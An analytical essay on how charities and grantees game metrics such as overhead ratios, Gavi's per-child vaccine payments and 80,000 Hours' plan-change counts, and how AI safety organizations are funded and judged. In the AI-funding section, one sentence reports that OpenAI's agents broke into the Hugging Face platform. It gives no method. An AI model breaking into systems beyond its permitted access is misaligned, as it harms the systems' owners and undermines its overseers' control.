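A donor who cares about results has reason to reject the overhead ratio. Suppose one charity has 10 percent overhead and vaccinates children at a program cost of $10 each, and another has 30 percent overhead and does it for $5. A $100 gift pays for nine vaccinations at the first charity and 14 at the second. The ratio is also an average, so a donor can't tell from it how the next $100 will be spent. A charity that already has an accountant and an office may be able to spend all of it on vaccinations.

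The campaign's own explanations can add to the confusion. Uchida, for example, lists the pay of an animal shelter's vets and animal carers as overhead, but under Form 990 rules it is program spending. Donors who share this misunderstanding may think a 30 percent overhead ratio means 30 percent of the money pays for staff, when the pay of most of a shelter's staff could be in the other 70 percent.

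Two of the three organizations that signed the letter still use the ratio. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance's *Wise Giving Guide* (2026) warns that pressure for unrealistically high program spending can do harm, and tells donors to be wary of claims that 100 percent of gifts go to programs. The same guide expects charities to spend at least 65 percent of their budget on programs and no more than 35 percent of the money they raise on fundraising.

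Charity Navigator has lowered its target for program spending from 85 percent to 70 percent, because new evidence showed that spending a higher share on programs does not always lead to more impact. It still scores this share, called the program ratio, for every charity whose finances it rates. The ratio is now one of about 45 to 50 measures, which also cover leadership, results and how a charity treats its staff. Charity Navigator's *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* (2026) adds new measures and keeps the existing ones.

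Charities therefore still have a reason to watch the ratio. Charity Navigator's *Tips to Improve Your Finance and Accountability Score* (2022) advises them to "be mindful of expense allocations". This is good advice for a charity that has mistakenly recorded program costs as management, but it could also encourage a charity to shift as much of its director's salary as it can from management to program costs.

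One of the 2026 additions is a tool for reporting results that calculates a cost per outcome. This is much closer to what donors want to know, but charities can game it too. They enter the program's budget themselves and label each result as a guess, an estimate or a direct measurement, and the last two earn a better score. A charity could leave out some costs or call a guess an estimate. Charity Navigator reviews each report, but a reviewer who sees only the form may not be able to detect either.

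### The ratio as a screen for extreme cases

Telling donors to ignore the ratio completely would be a mistake, because they can use it to recognize some bad charities without a study of outcomes. Lecy and Searing give the example of the Cancer Fund of America, which spent more than two thirds of its budget on fundraising and 13 times as much on salaries for the founder's relatives as on programs.

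A minimum standard also creates less pressure than a ranking. If a charity only has to keep overhead below 35 percent, it gains nothing by cutting from 20 percent to 15. But a charity at 38 percent has a strong reason to relabel enough overhead as program spending to get under the limit. Researchers could look for this by checking whether unusually many charities report overhead just below such limits.

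Most nonprofits in the tax data reported overhead below 30 percent, so these limits don't affect them. But some good charities will exceed them. Altamimi and Liu found that museum attendance was highest at 35 percent overhead, which only just meets the BBB Wise Giving Alliance's standard and misses Charity Navigator's target. The Alliance makes exceptions for charities that can show their spending is reasonable, such as new ones and those whose causes carry a stigma, but a donor who only glances at the overhead figure probably won't.

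The screen works only on charities that report their costs. The charity that voided its checks to other charities and kept the money would have passed easily. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance partly deals with this by relying more on audited accounts than on the Form 990 and by failing any charity that falsely reports no fundraising costs. Donors can likewise be as suspicious of a ratio near zero as of one above 50 percent.

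### Whether donors changed

There is little sign that donors stopped caring about overhead after 2013. Hung, Lu and Hung found that the link between a higher price and lower donations was stronger in more recent data, perhaps because information about charities had become easier to find. But their data span decades, and they did not compare the years before and after the letter. Donors might have become even more sensitive without it. In a survey that Uchida cites, 61 percent of donors said they choose charities by how well the charities use their money, which could equally mean low overhead or good results.

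The letter could not easily change how donors choose charities, because few donors read open letters from charity evaluators, and those who did could still find the program ratio in Charity Navigator's ratings. Charities that advertise how much of each dollar goes to programs reach far more people than the letter did. Gneezy doubts that trying to educate many small donors would work, and points out that a charity's impact is hard to measure, so donors have little besides overhead to judge by.

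Some large funders have changed. The Ford Foundation now sets aside 20 to 25 percent of its grants for overhead, according to Ohio State News' *How nonprofits can become more resilient*, which describes this as a sign that the cycle may be breaking. Institutions were already less sensitive to overhead, so this is weak evidence about ordinary donors. Sending the education foundation's four letters to a new sample would be a better test. If the overhead-free version still raises three times as much as the control, the campaign has not changed what small donors want.

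## Metric gaming when one funder dominates

A charity can explain its accounts to one large funder and answer the funder's questions, but it can't do that with thousands of small donors, who will judge it by whatever ratio they look at. Most of the evidence on metric gaming comes from charities with many donors or from universities facing a fixed state formula. Researchers know much less about high donor concentration, where an organization or field depends on one or a few funders. Such concentration could make gaming rarer or more common.

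### Why concentration could cut either way

Checking a charity's reports is worth more to a large donor than to a small one. Suppose 10,000 people each give a charity $100, and an accountant could find and stop $50,000 of waste for a $2,000 fee. The audit would save 25 times its cost, but a donor who bought it alone would spend $2,000 to save $5 of their own gift. Everyone therefore leaves it to someone else, and nobody hires the accountant. A foundation that gave the whole $1 million would. It could also refuse to pay until it had seen the books.

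Dependence on one funder also raises the reward for pleasing it. If a charity has ten equal funders, a flattering report that wins one of them over secures a tenth of its budget, and may annoy the other nine if they want different things. With a single funder, a report written to suit that funder's tastes can secure the whole budget. Getting caught gaming its metrics is also worse for the charity, because it has no other donors to fall back on.

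These arguments conflict less once we separate claims that a funder can check from claims that it can't. A charity has little to gain from inventing participants if its funder can phone the people it lists. It has more to gain from praising the funder's favorite theory, since nobody can prove the praise is insincere. Concentrated funding should therefore reduce fabrication and increase conformity, as long as the funder checks. But the funder may not want to check. Goodhart remarked that authorities overlook manipulation when they want to show success, and this applies equally to a foundation whose staff chose the grant.

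### Gavi's payments per child

Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, ran the best-documented scheme in which one funder paid an explicit price for each reported result. From 2000 it offered eligible governments $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating with three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP3). The counts came from the governments' own records.

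Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, compared the official figures with household surveys, which ask families directly about their children's vaccinations. These are the totals up to 2006 for the 51 countries that received payments, with uncertainty ranges in brackets:

| | Official reports | Household surveys |
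|---|---|---|
| Additional children vaccinated | 13.9 million | 7.4 million (5.7 to 9.2 million) |
| Payments | $290 million (actual) | $150 million ($115 to $184 million) at $20 per child |

Gavi overpaid by more than $100 million even if vaccination coverage was at the top of the survey range. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was almost 100 percent when survey estimates were close to 50 percent.

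Some of this gap would exist without the payments. Lim and colleagues also found large differences between official and survey figures during an earlier worldwide vaccination campaign. Eight of the 51 countries underreported their increase and lost money as a result, which looks like poor record-keeping. To isolate the effect of the payments, Lim and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time that affected all of them. They found that the gap still widened when a country started receiving payments.

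Measles vaccination, which the scheme did not cover, provides a further check. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) used 91 surveys from 41 African countries to compare it with DTP3, for which the scheme paid $20 a child. Both vaccines go to young children through much the same clinics, so an outdated census or a badly run ministry should distort both figures in similar ways.

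In slides presenting the work, Sandefur and Glassman report that official DTP3 coverage rose 4.6 percent more than survey coverage after 2000. The gap for measles, which had no payment attached, also widened by about half as much, leaving an extra 2.3 percent for DTP3. If clerks who inflated the DTP3 figures tended to inflate the measles figures too, the comparison understates the effect of the payments. But if official statistics were getting worse for unrelated reasons, 2.3 percent is the better estimate.

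Either figure is much smaller than the near doubling that Lim and colleagues found. Much of the difference arises because Gavi paid for increases. When a funder does this, a small exaggeration can greatly raise the payment. For example, if a country with a million infants raises its true coverage from 60 percent to 63 but reports 66, it overstates its coverage by only about 5 percent. But it gets paid for 60,000 additional children instead of 30,000, or $1.2 million instead of $600,000.

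Sandefur and Glassman think governments were misleading Gavi, but in primary education they found schools misleading governments. Several African countries abolished school fees and gave schools a grant for each pupil instead. *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, a Center for Global Development summary of the work, reports that official enrollment exceeded survey estimates by 2.4 percentage points before the change, and that the gap then grew by about 10 points. In Kenya between 1998 and 2003, the year it abolished fees, official enrollment rose by 18 points while surveys showed a fall of nearly 4. Some of the extra pupils in the official figures may have enrolled and then stopped coming, which a survey could miss or record differently.

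Schools seem to have fooled a national government even though it is their dominant funder and has its own inspectors. But the government has to monitor thousands of schools, just as Gavi had to rely on figures from thousands of clinics, whereas a foundation that funds a nonprofit with ten employees can meet every employee.

### What Gavi changed

Gavi froze the payments within a week of the study's publication, according to Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments. Study reveals bogus vaccine reporting* (2008). In response, Gavi pointed out that the study had found no misuse of the money, and maintained that paying for performance had got more children vaccinated. The World Health Organization and UNICEF stood by their own coverage estimates, which the study had also found too high.

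A commentator at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, thought the truth usually lay between the official figures and the surveys. Parents forget doses and lose vaccination cards, so surveys can understate coverage. But if parents forget equally often every year, this affects the estimated level of coverage much more than its estimated growth, and Gavi's payments were based on growth.

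The scheme was defunct by 2014, when *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (Fan and McQueston, 2014) argued that checking reported figures had become more feasible. Gavi has since used the gap between official and survey estimates as a measure of data quality, and reported that the gap had been stable since 2017. Another analysis from the Center for Global Development found that countries, especially the poorest, have become increasingly over-optimistic about their vaccination rates in the past few decades. Over-reporting evidently continued after the payments ended, perhaps because ministries still have targets to meet.

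Gavi had far more reason to check than a small donor does. If a survey cost $1 million, the $140 million overpayment would have paid for nearly three in each of the 51 countries. But surveys can't reliably detect small changes. A survey of 1,000 children that finds 65 percent coverage has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the margin for a change between two such surveys is about 4 points. Surveys of this size could expose Niger's figures but couldn't show whether a country had really improved by 3 points. Gavi also raises its own money from governments and foundations, so a rising count of vaccinated children helped it too, though nothing in these studies shows that this made it slower to check.

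Donors can distort work even when they don't tie money to any metric. *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Center for Global Development and the African Population and Health Research Center, 2014) reports that in many African countries, foreign donors are the main funders of nearly all core data collection. Staff at national statistics offices can raise their take-home pay by working on donors' surveys and attending their workshops, and some offices have left censuses and records of births and deaths undone for years. This is effort shift, and the donors' surveys may still be accurate.

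### How pay for agreement produces "yes men"

Many funders read a report and simply decide whether they think the work is good. Gaming then means working out what the reader wants to hear. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this can happen even if the reader wants nothing but the truth. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model in plain terms. With the reasoning filled in, it goes like this:

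1. A boss needs to estimate something, such as how many people a program will help. Nobody will ever find out the true number.
2. A worker can investigate. The harder the worker tries, the more accurate the worker's estimate becomes.
3. The boss also has a rough estimate. Since the truth never comes out, the boss can reward accuracy only by paying more when the worker's report is close to the boss's own estimate.
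4. This works well if the worker has no idea what the boss thinks. Both estimates center on the truth, so the worker's best guess at the boss's estimate is whatever the investigation found, and a more careful investigation gets closer on average.
5. If the worker picks up a hint about the boss's view, the report that earns the most lies somewhere between the finding and the hint.

With w for the weight that the worker gives to the hint, the best-paid report is:

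report = (1 − w) × finding + w × hint

The weight w is larger when the hint is more reliable. Suppose the investigation suggests that the program will help 40 people, but the worker has heard that the boss expects 60. If the hint and the finding are equally good guides to the boss's estimate, w is one half and the worker reports 50. The boss can't work back to 40 without knowing what the worker had heard. If the boss has announced the 60 in a meeting, w is 1, so the worker reports 60 and has no reason to investigate.

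Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued for flat pay for a different reason, which is that incentive pay can shift effort toward the tasks that are measured. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) is about superiors who favor some workers over others. Firms respond by tying pay less closely to performance and by following bureaucratic rules, even when everyone can see that the rules lead to the wrong decision in a particular case. Having someone check the superiors' decisions does not easily solve the problem, partly because it can create yes men.

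A funder could do the equivalent by giving longer grants that depend less on the latest report, or by not disclosing its opinions. But applicants who don't know what a funder wants will waste time on proposals it would never support. The model also assumes that the truth is never revealed. A funder that can wait five years and see what happened can reward grantees for having been right, including those who disagreed with it.

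Even strong agreement between a funder and its grantees is poor evidence that the grantees are slanting their reports to please it. The funder may be right, or it may have chosen grantees who already shared its view. In the second case nobody has misreported anything, but the funder still hears its own opinion from all of them.

### Civil servants who knew their evaluator

*Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a large experiment in China on how people behave when they know whose opinion counts. The experiment involved two provincial governments that employed 3,785 recent graduates in rural townships on two-year contracts. Most of the graduates wanted a permanent post afterwards. Each had two supervisors of equal rank, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader, who both assigned work.

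The researchers randomly picked one of each graduate's two supervisors to be the evaluator, whose rating alone would count. In September 2017 they told two thirds of the graduates which supervisor had been picked. They told the other third only that a random draw at the end of the evaluation cycle would decide. They did not tell any of the supervisors who had been picked. In June 2018 they collected ratings from both supervisors and from colleagues in the same office, whose opinions had no effect on anyone's career.

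Hiding which supervisor will evaluate a graduate should change which work raises the graduate's rating most. Suppose an hour on work that both supervisors value raises the rating either would give by 0.7 points, while an hour on one supervisor's pet project raises that supervisor's rating by 1 point and doesn't affect the other's. A graduate who knows that this supervisor is the evaluator gains more from the pet project. If either supervisor is equally likely to be the evaluator, the pet project adds only half a point on average, so the graduate gains more from the shared work.

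When graduates knew the evaluator, switching the role from one supervisor to the other moved the difference between their ratings by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale. This means that evaluators rated the same person about 0.16 points higher than the other supervisor did. When graduates didn't know, the ratings showed no such difference. Hiding the evaluator had these effects:

| Measure | Change when the evaluator was hidden |
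|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1 to 7) | +0.22 |
| Other supervisor's rating (1 to 7) | +0.22 |
| Evaluator's rating (1 to 7) | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Monthly pay, including bonuses | +2.3% |

The improvement in colleagues' ratings was about as large as the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Colleagues might also have marked people down for currying favor, which would bias their ratings as a measure of the work. The pay figures are a partial check, because some bonuses depend on things such as attendance and overtime. Among nurses, the difference in pay equaled the pay for nearly six extra night shifts a month, but there were only 193 nurses and the confidence interval includes zero.

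Graduates who knew their evaluator tried harder to please that person, but they got no higher ratings from their evaluators than graduates who had to guess who theirs would be, and they got lower ratings from everyone else. On these measures, concentrating the power to reward in one known person made the work worse and didn't detectably benefit that person.

Most of what de Janvry and colleagues could observe was graduates shifting their effort. Graduates improved more in the areas that a known evaluator considered important, and were 7 percentage points more likely to name one of a supervisor's tasks as their most important when that supervisor was the evaluator. The evidence of flattery is indirect. Graduates who knew their evaluator were 3 percentage points more likely to say that managing their relationship with their supervisors was the hardest part of the job. Evaluators also gave higher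 ratings to graduates from their home county, but only when the graduates knew who was evaluating them, so the favoritism seems to have depended on graduates knowing whom to approach.

Some supervisors could have guessed their role and become kinder or more attentive. Among supervisors whose graduates knew who the evaluator was, about two thirds said they found out whether they were the evaluator only after they had finished rating. The difference in ratings was nearly the same whether or not the supervisors knew. Another weakness is that a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs, though dropout was similar in both groups.

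For a graduate, not knowing which supervisor will evaluate them is much like having two evaluators with equal weight, so the experiment comes close to testing concentration. But both supervisors worked in the same office and presumably wanted many of the same things. Two foundations with different theories of what works could make conflicting demands on a nonprofit, which might spend its time writing two sets of reports. The experiment also didn't test whether graduates changed what they told their supervisors, which is Prendergast's subject. A funder with several program officers could study this by randomly telling some grantees which officer will decide on their renewal. Outside readers could then compare how closely each group's reports match the deciding officer's known opinions.

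### Large donors as monitors

If large donors check more, the nonprofits they support should report their finances more accurately. One sign of poor reporting is a program ratio that never changes, which Ling and Roberts found surprisingly often among large American nonprofits. *The Effect of Governance on Nonprofit Reporting*, a conference paper on the same problem, compared the influence of boards, audit committees, auditors, lenders, state regulators and donors who restrict their gifts to specific purposes. Only these donors seemed to prevent unchanged ratios, and they were more effective when they had more control.

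That fits the idea that large donors monitor the accounts, but restricted gifts could also explain it. A restricted gift often pays for a specific project, so program spending jumps when the project starts and falls when it ends. The ratio would then change even if the donor never looked at the accounts.

In China, foundations with foreign institutional donors were slightly less likely to report spending nothing on fundraising, which is a common sign of misreporting. Harris, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Are Foreign Donors Good Monitors?*, studied 2,567 foundations between 2005 and 2014 and put the difference at 3 percent. The difference was larger where a foundation had no big domestic donor, and disappeared where the national government supervised the foundation. Once a foundation has one careful monitor, others may therefore add little. But foreign donors may also have picked foundations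 that already reported their spending honestly.

The type of donor seems to matter as well as the size of the gift. *The Effect of Large Corporate Donors on Non-profit Performance* (Finley, Hall and colleagues, 2021) looked at gifts of $1 million or more. Nonprofits that received them from companies later had higher program ratios, more revenue per employee and better returns on fundraising. There was little evidence of the same effect for large gifts from foundations or individuals. The improvements after corporate gifts were small, and a typical gift was associated with about 2.7 percent more revenue per employee. Most of the nonprofits with a large corporate gift had also received one from a foundation or an individual, so the effects are hard to separate.

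A higher program ratio is also ambiguous, because nonprofits can raise it by relabelling overhead as program spending. Finley and colleagues expect companies to be better than other donors at noticing such relabelling. If companies aren't better at it, some of the improvement could come from the gaming that a good monitor is supposed to stop.

Some very large donors deliberately put no restrictions on how grantees spend their gifts. The philanthropist MacKenzie Scott has given nonprofits billions of dollars this way. Walsh (2025), in *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?*, compared 567 recipients with similar nonprofits that got nothing. The gifts averaged $8.4 million, almost as much as the recipients' annual revenue. Within two years, relative to the comparison group, pay had risen by 9 percent for the highest-paid employee, by 13.6 percent for the next four and by 5.8 percent for staff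 below them. The share of spending on overhead did not change, which is evidence against the starvation cycle, since nonprofits short of computers and accountants should have spent a larger share on them.

Walsh treats the executives' raises as a sign that managers benefit when donors set no conditions, but acknowledges that higher pay may have made staff more productive or kept them from leaving. Nonprofits often pay less than companies, so some of these raises may have been overdue. Scott attached no metrics to the gifts, so the raises are not an example of metric gaming.

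Restricting gifts can also do harm. A study by ChiaKo Hung and Jessica Berrett, described in The NonProfit Times, linked restricted gifts to lower program output at American arts nonprofits from 2011 to 2018. A theater that can spend a grant only on a touring production can't use it to fix the roof. Donors who restrict their gifts may therefore get more accurate accounts, but from a less effective organization.

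All these studies measure accounts, pay or output. None tests whether nonprofits change their opinions to suit a large donor, which is the effect the theory predicts will do the most damage when funding is concentrated. Good accounts are weak evidence against this effect, since a research group can record every dollar correctly and still choose only questions its funder likes.

Other donors may also check less once a large funder has approved an organization. In the two years after Scott's gifts, recipients raised more in other donations than similar nonprofits did, and the difference equaled 64 percent of the average gift. Publicity or extra fundraising could explain the difference. But if the new donors assumed that Scott's team had already vetted the recipients, those nonprofits gained funders without anyone else examining their work.

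## How AI safety organizations are funded and judged

AI safety has a dominant funder too. Coefficient Giving, which used the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, lists Coefficient with twelve other funders, including Manifund itself:

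| Funder | What it is | 2025 ($ millions) | Expected 2026 ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled money from over a dozen donors | not listed | 100 |
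| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Joint grant rounds for several donors | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that also makes grants | 0 | 11 |
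| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | not listed | 10 |
| Manifund | Platform for public funding proposals | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient gave about 72 percent of the listed money in 2025 and should give about 54 percent in 2026. Both shares are rough. Many of the figures are Manifund's best guesses, and some money, such as Coefficient's grants to BlueDot, appears in two rows. Coefficient's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, and Macroscopic's $100 million also covers causes such as animal welfare. But Coefficient's public records are incomplete. They showed $287 million in grants for 2026 so far, but left out three grants totaling more than $240 million.

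The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is especially uncertain. In June the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but by November it had not published a list of them. Without the $250 million, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62 percent.

The money is also more concentrated than it appears from the list of organizations. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and was expected to put about $5 million into Lightcone Commons' first round. Adding these to Coefficient's total gives 56 percent.

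### Dependence on the largest funder

How much each organization relies on its largest funder matters more than how many funders the field has. An adviser to large donors has proposed a practical test, which is to ask whether anyone else could replace the main funder if it stopped giving. The adviser would gain if large donors spread their money more widely.

A list of funders doesn't show how much each one gave. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI thanked a "diverse group" of backers for their commitments in 2025 and named five. But Coefficient's grant record, as copied by Longterm Wiki (2026), shows a single grant to FAR.AI of $28.7 million over three years. If the announcement includes that grant and the total was only slightly above $30 million, Coefficient supplied more than 90% of the money.

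That grant is worth about $9.6 million a year. To replace it, SFF would have needed more than a quarter of what it gave in 2025, and Schmidt Sciences would have needed nearly its whole AI safety budget. Longview could have replaced the grant more easily, but only by dropping other groups or finding new donors.

Nobody seems to have published what share of each AI safety organization's income comes from its largest funder. Manifund's Trace database, which covers more than 4,900 grants, could be used to make a rough estimate, but missing grants would distort it.

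### New money from AI companies

Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding is falling even though it is giving more, because other funders are growing faster. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Longview directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. It was aiming for $200 million in 2026, although it has since taken down the page with that target.

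Funding for AI safety could grow much further. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The figure comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at $370 billion and assumed that they would give away a tenth each year. Most of this may go to other causes, but if one dollar in twenty went to AI safety, it would match the total AI safety funding expected for 2026.

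Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but the pledges are not legally binding, so some of this money may never arrive.

This money would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but more dependent on the value of a few AI companies. If their shares fell, many donors would have less to give at the same time. Some grantees also investigate these companies. Redwood Research relies on philanthropy and received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025. It helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. If OpenAI shareholders had funded Redwood's work, it would have been investigating a company its donors partly owned.

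Some funders try to avoid this conflict. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. When Coefficient invests in a for-profit AI company, it normally donates the shares to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the companies its policy grants might affect.

### How funders choose

Most of this money is closed to uninvited applicants. Funders that take general applications account for about 8 percent of the expected 2026 total. Coefficient also invites proposals for certain kinds of work, such as training programs, but finds most of its grants through its own research. Macroscopic doesn't reply to most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety. According to *Find funding fast*, a few large funds distribute most AI safety funding privately.

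A group that wants money from these funders has to come to their attention, so its reputation probably matters before anyone reads its results.

The most detailed criticism of how funders decide comes from the former head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, who wrote in 2025 that the major funders apply no formal criteria to most AI governance applications. The critic was not a neutral observer, since all five of the largest institutional funders had turned down the center's requests for money, and it stopped operating that year. However, the critic sent the funders a draft before publishing and reported that their corrections did not undermine the main point.

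Some AI safety funders do have explicit criteria. Open Philanthropy published six considerations for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgment and cost-effectiveness. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored applications from −5 to +5, and the fund approved those whose average passed a threshold. Longview attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends, which donors can later compare with what happened.

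The critic could not find any statement of how much each consideration counts or what would earn a good score. The rejection letters gave at most a few general reasons. They are weak evidence of how funders decide, because a funder may have a careful internal assessment that it doesn't send to applicants. But funders' own remarks suggest that much of the process is informal. On an older page about comparing grants, Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it sometimes has little besides intuition to rely on. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told the critic that cost-effectiveness is so hard to estimate that grantmakers mostly have to make their best qualitative guess.

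Outsiders also seem to misunderstand what funders want. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that misconceptions about what its team funds in AI, and why, were becoming more common.

The critic wanted funders to publish scoring sheets that count things such as meetings, papers or laws per dollar. The critic modeled this on federal funding for homelessness services, after helping to run competitions there that awarded points for results such as providing as many apartments as promised. One grantmaker objected that advocates scored on meetings with Congress would arrange hundreds of pointless ones with junior staff. The critic proposed scoring the quality of the meetings as well.

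That would help, but someone then has to judge quality, which brings back much of the subjectivity that the scoring sheet was supposed to remove. The comparison with homelessness is also limited, because an apartment is what a homeless person needs, whereas a meeting with an official is useful only if it changes something. The critic's argument that written scores would make funders more consistent is more convincing. A funder could get that benefit without publishing the weights, although applicants would still have to guess what the funder wanted.

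Funders could check their grantees closely. Coefficient's public records list 232 grants in these areas for 2025, and Manifund estimates that the equivalent of 75 full-time staff work on them, or about one for every three grants. Gavi, by contrast, relied on records from thousands of clinics. But Coefficient's staff also have to find new grants, and Coefficient is trying to make decisions faster while giving away much more money.

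### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF divides the decision among many people. Evaluators (twelve in 2026) state how valuable the first dollars to each applicant would be and how quickly that value falls as the applicant gets more. The donors say how much weight to give each evaluator, and software uses these answers to divide the money.

SFF's process favors applicants that one evaluator loves over those that everyone mildly likes. Suppose one judge gives a project 5 and another gives it 0. Under the Long-Term Future Fund's system, the project averages 2.5, below the fund's threshold when it was 2.9. At SFF, the first judge's enthusiasm can be enough to get it funded. Applicants have less reason to suit everyone's taste, but a project that most evaluators think is harmful can also be funded.

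Quick grants filter applicants before that stage. About 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for these grants, and receiving one guarantees an applicant a place in the next round. More than 95 percent of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received a quick grant.

In its 2026 round, SFF recommended $63 million across 115 grants, though it had expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million. The chief executive of the company that runs the process conceded that it had caused "confusion and uncertainty", and that some applications that evaluators had recommended did not go forward. SFF also withdrew one researcher's grant because of public statements it considered contrary to its values. Donors and organizers still make the final decisions, regardless of the software's recommendations.

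Other funders share judges. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, and the founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program. An applicant rejected by one fund may therefore face the same evaluator at another.

### What organizations report

AI safety organizations have no common set of measures, so they choose which numbers to report. Research groups can count papers and citations, and training programs can count the jobs their alumni get. Advocacy groups can report media mentions, meetings with officials or edits to bills.

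Many also report money raised. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organizations, reports 30 organizations and companies launched, 200 career transitions supported and $500 million in follow-on funding. BlueDot reports that participants in its incubator have raised more than $10 million from others.

Follow-on funding shows that somebody else thought the work was worth paying for. But when one funder supplies more than half the money, follow-on funding largely measures that funder's opinion. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that got its first $143,000 through Manifund in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund's early grant may well have been good, but Coefficient's funding is evidence that Coefficient agreed, not that the research made AI safer.

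Manifund also argues that a few successes can prove the value of its program, because a small number of grants do most of the good. But if one new group in a hundred does very well no matter who funds it, a funder that backs 200 at random can expect two successes to report. To judge how well a funder chooses, a donor would need to know how all 200 groups turned out.

### How a count steered 80,000 Hours

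80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and now concentrates on AI, has published an unusually full account of what happened when it set targets for the number of "significant plan changes" it caused. 80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change* counted a change whenever someone reported that the organization had caused them to change their intended career in a way they thought would do more good. It left the harder questions, such as whether the person would have changed anyway, to a separate evaluation every year or two.

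In May 2015, 80,000 Hours set a target of 50 plan changes a month by October 2016, and in October 2016 it recorded more than 200. Staff had seen that they could raise the count with lots of small changes, so in October 2015 they began rating each change 0.1, 1 or 10 by its expected impact. Its *Update on number of significant plan changes* shows that the raw count for 2015 rose 377 percent, while the weighted count rose 120 percent.

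The weighted count then became the new target. 80,000 Hours (2016) reported in its annual review that it had tripled the monthly rate and planned to triple it again in 2017. It also used the figure in an appeal to donors.

The new target conflicted with its strategy. Staff had decided to focus on the changes rated 10, such as someone taking a job in AI safety research, but these took about two years from a person's first contact. Changes rated 1, such as someone pledging to donate a tenth of their income, came faster and made up about 70 percent of the weighted total in 2016. Suppose a month spent on the introductory career guide produces 30 changes rated 1 this year, while a month spent on specialist articles produces five changes rated 10 in two years. The specialist articles are worth more by the metric's own weights, 50 points to 30, but they add nothing to this year's figure.

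Staff also came to believe that some changes rated 10 were worth 100 times as much as those rated 1. They dropped the target halfway through 2017 and aimed for 40 changes rated 10 instead. They recorded 50, up from 19 the year before, according to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017).

80,000 Hours then added ratings of 100 and 1,000. The total grew by 31 percent in 2017 under the old weights and doubled under the new ones. A single person rated 1,000 could account for as much as two fifths of the new total. 80,000 Hours published both versions, but the growth rate a donor saw depended heavily on the organization's judgments about its own results.

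Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), later interviewed some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review. When she asked more detailed questions, several gave 80,000 Hours much less credit than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that 80,000 Hours had overstated its impact on the plan changes it tracked by a factor of two. At the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours had expected Open Philanthropy to provide a third to a half of the money it was raising. A large donor therefore found an error that small donors were unlikely to look for.

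80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* calls this the organization's most important mistake discovered in 2019, and attributes it to being too credulous about how easily it could change people's careers. Staff had also gradually raised their standard for a rating of 10, which made the 2018 count of career changes with that rating about 20 percent too low. Because that error went against the organization's interest, it supports the view that the mistakes were honest. But people who found work through an adviser have reason to be generous when the adviser asks how much it helped, so even honest staff would tend to get answers that were too favorable.

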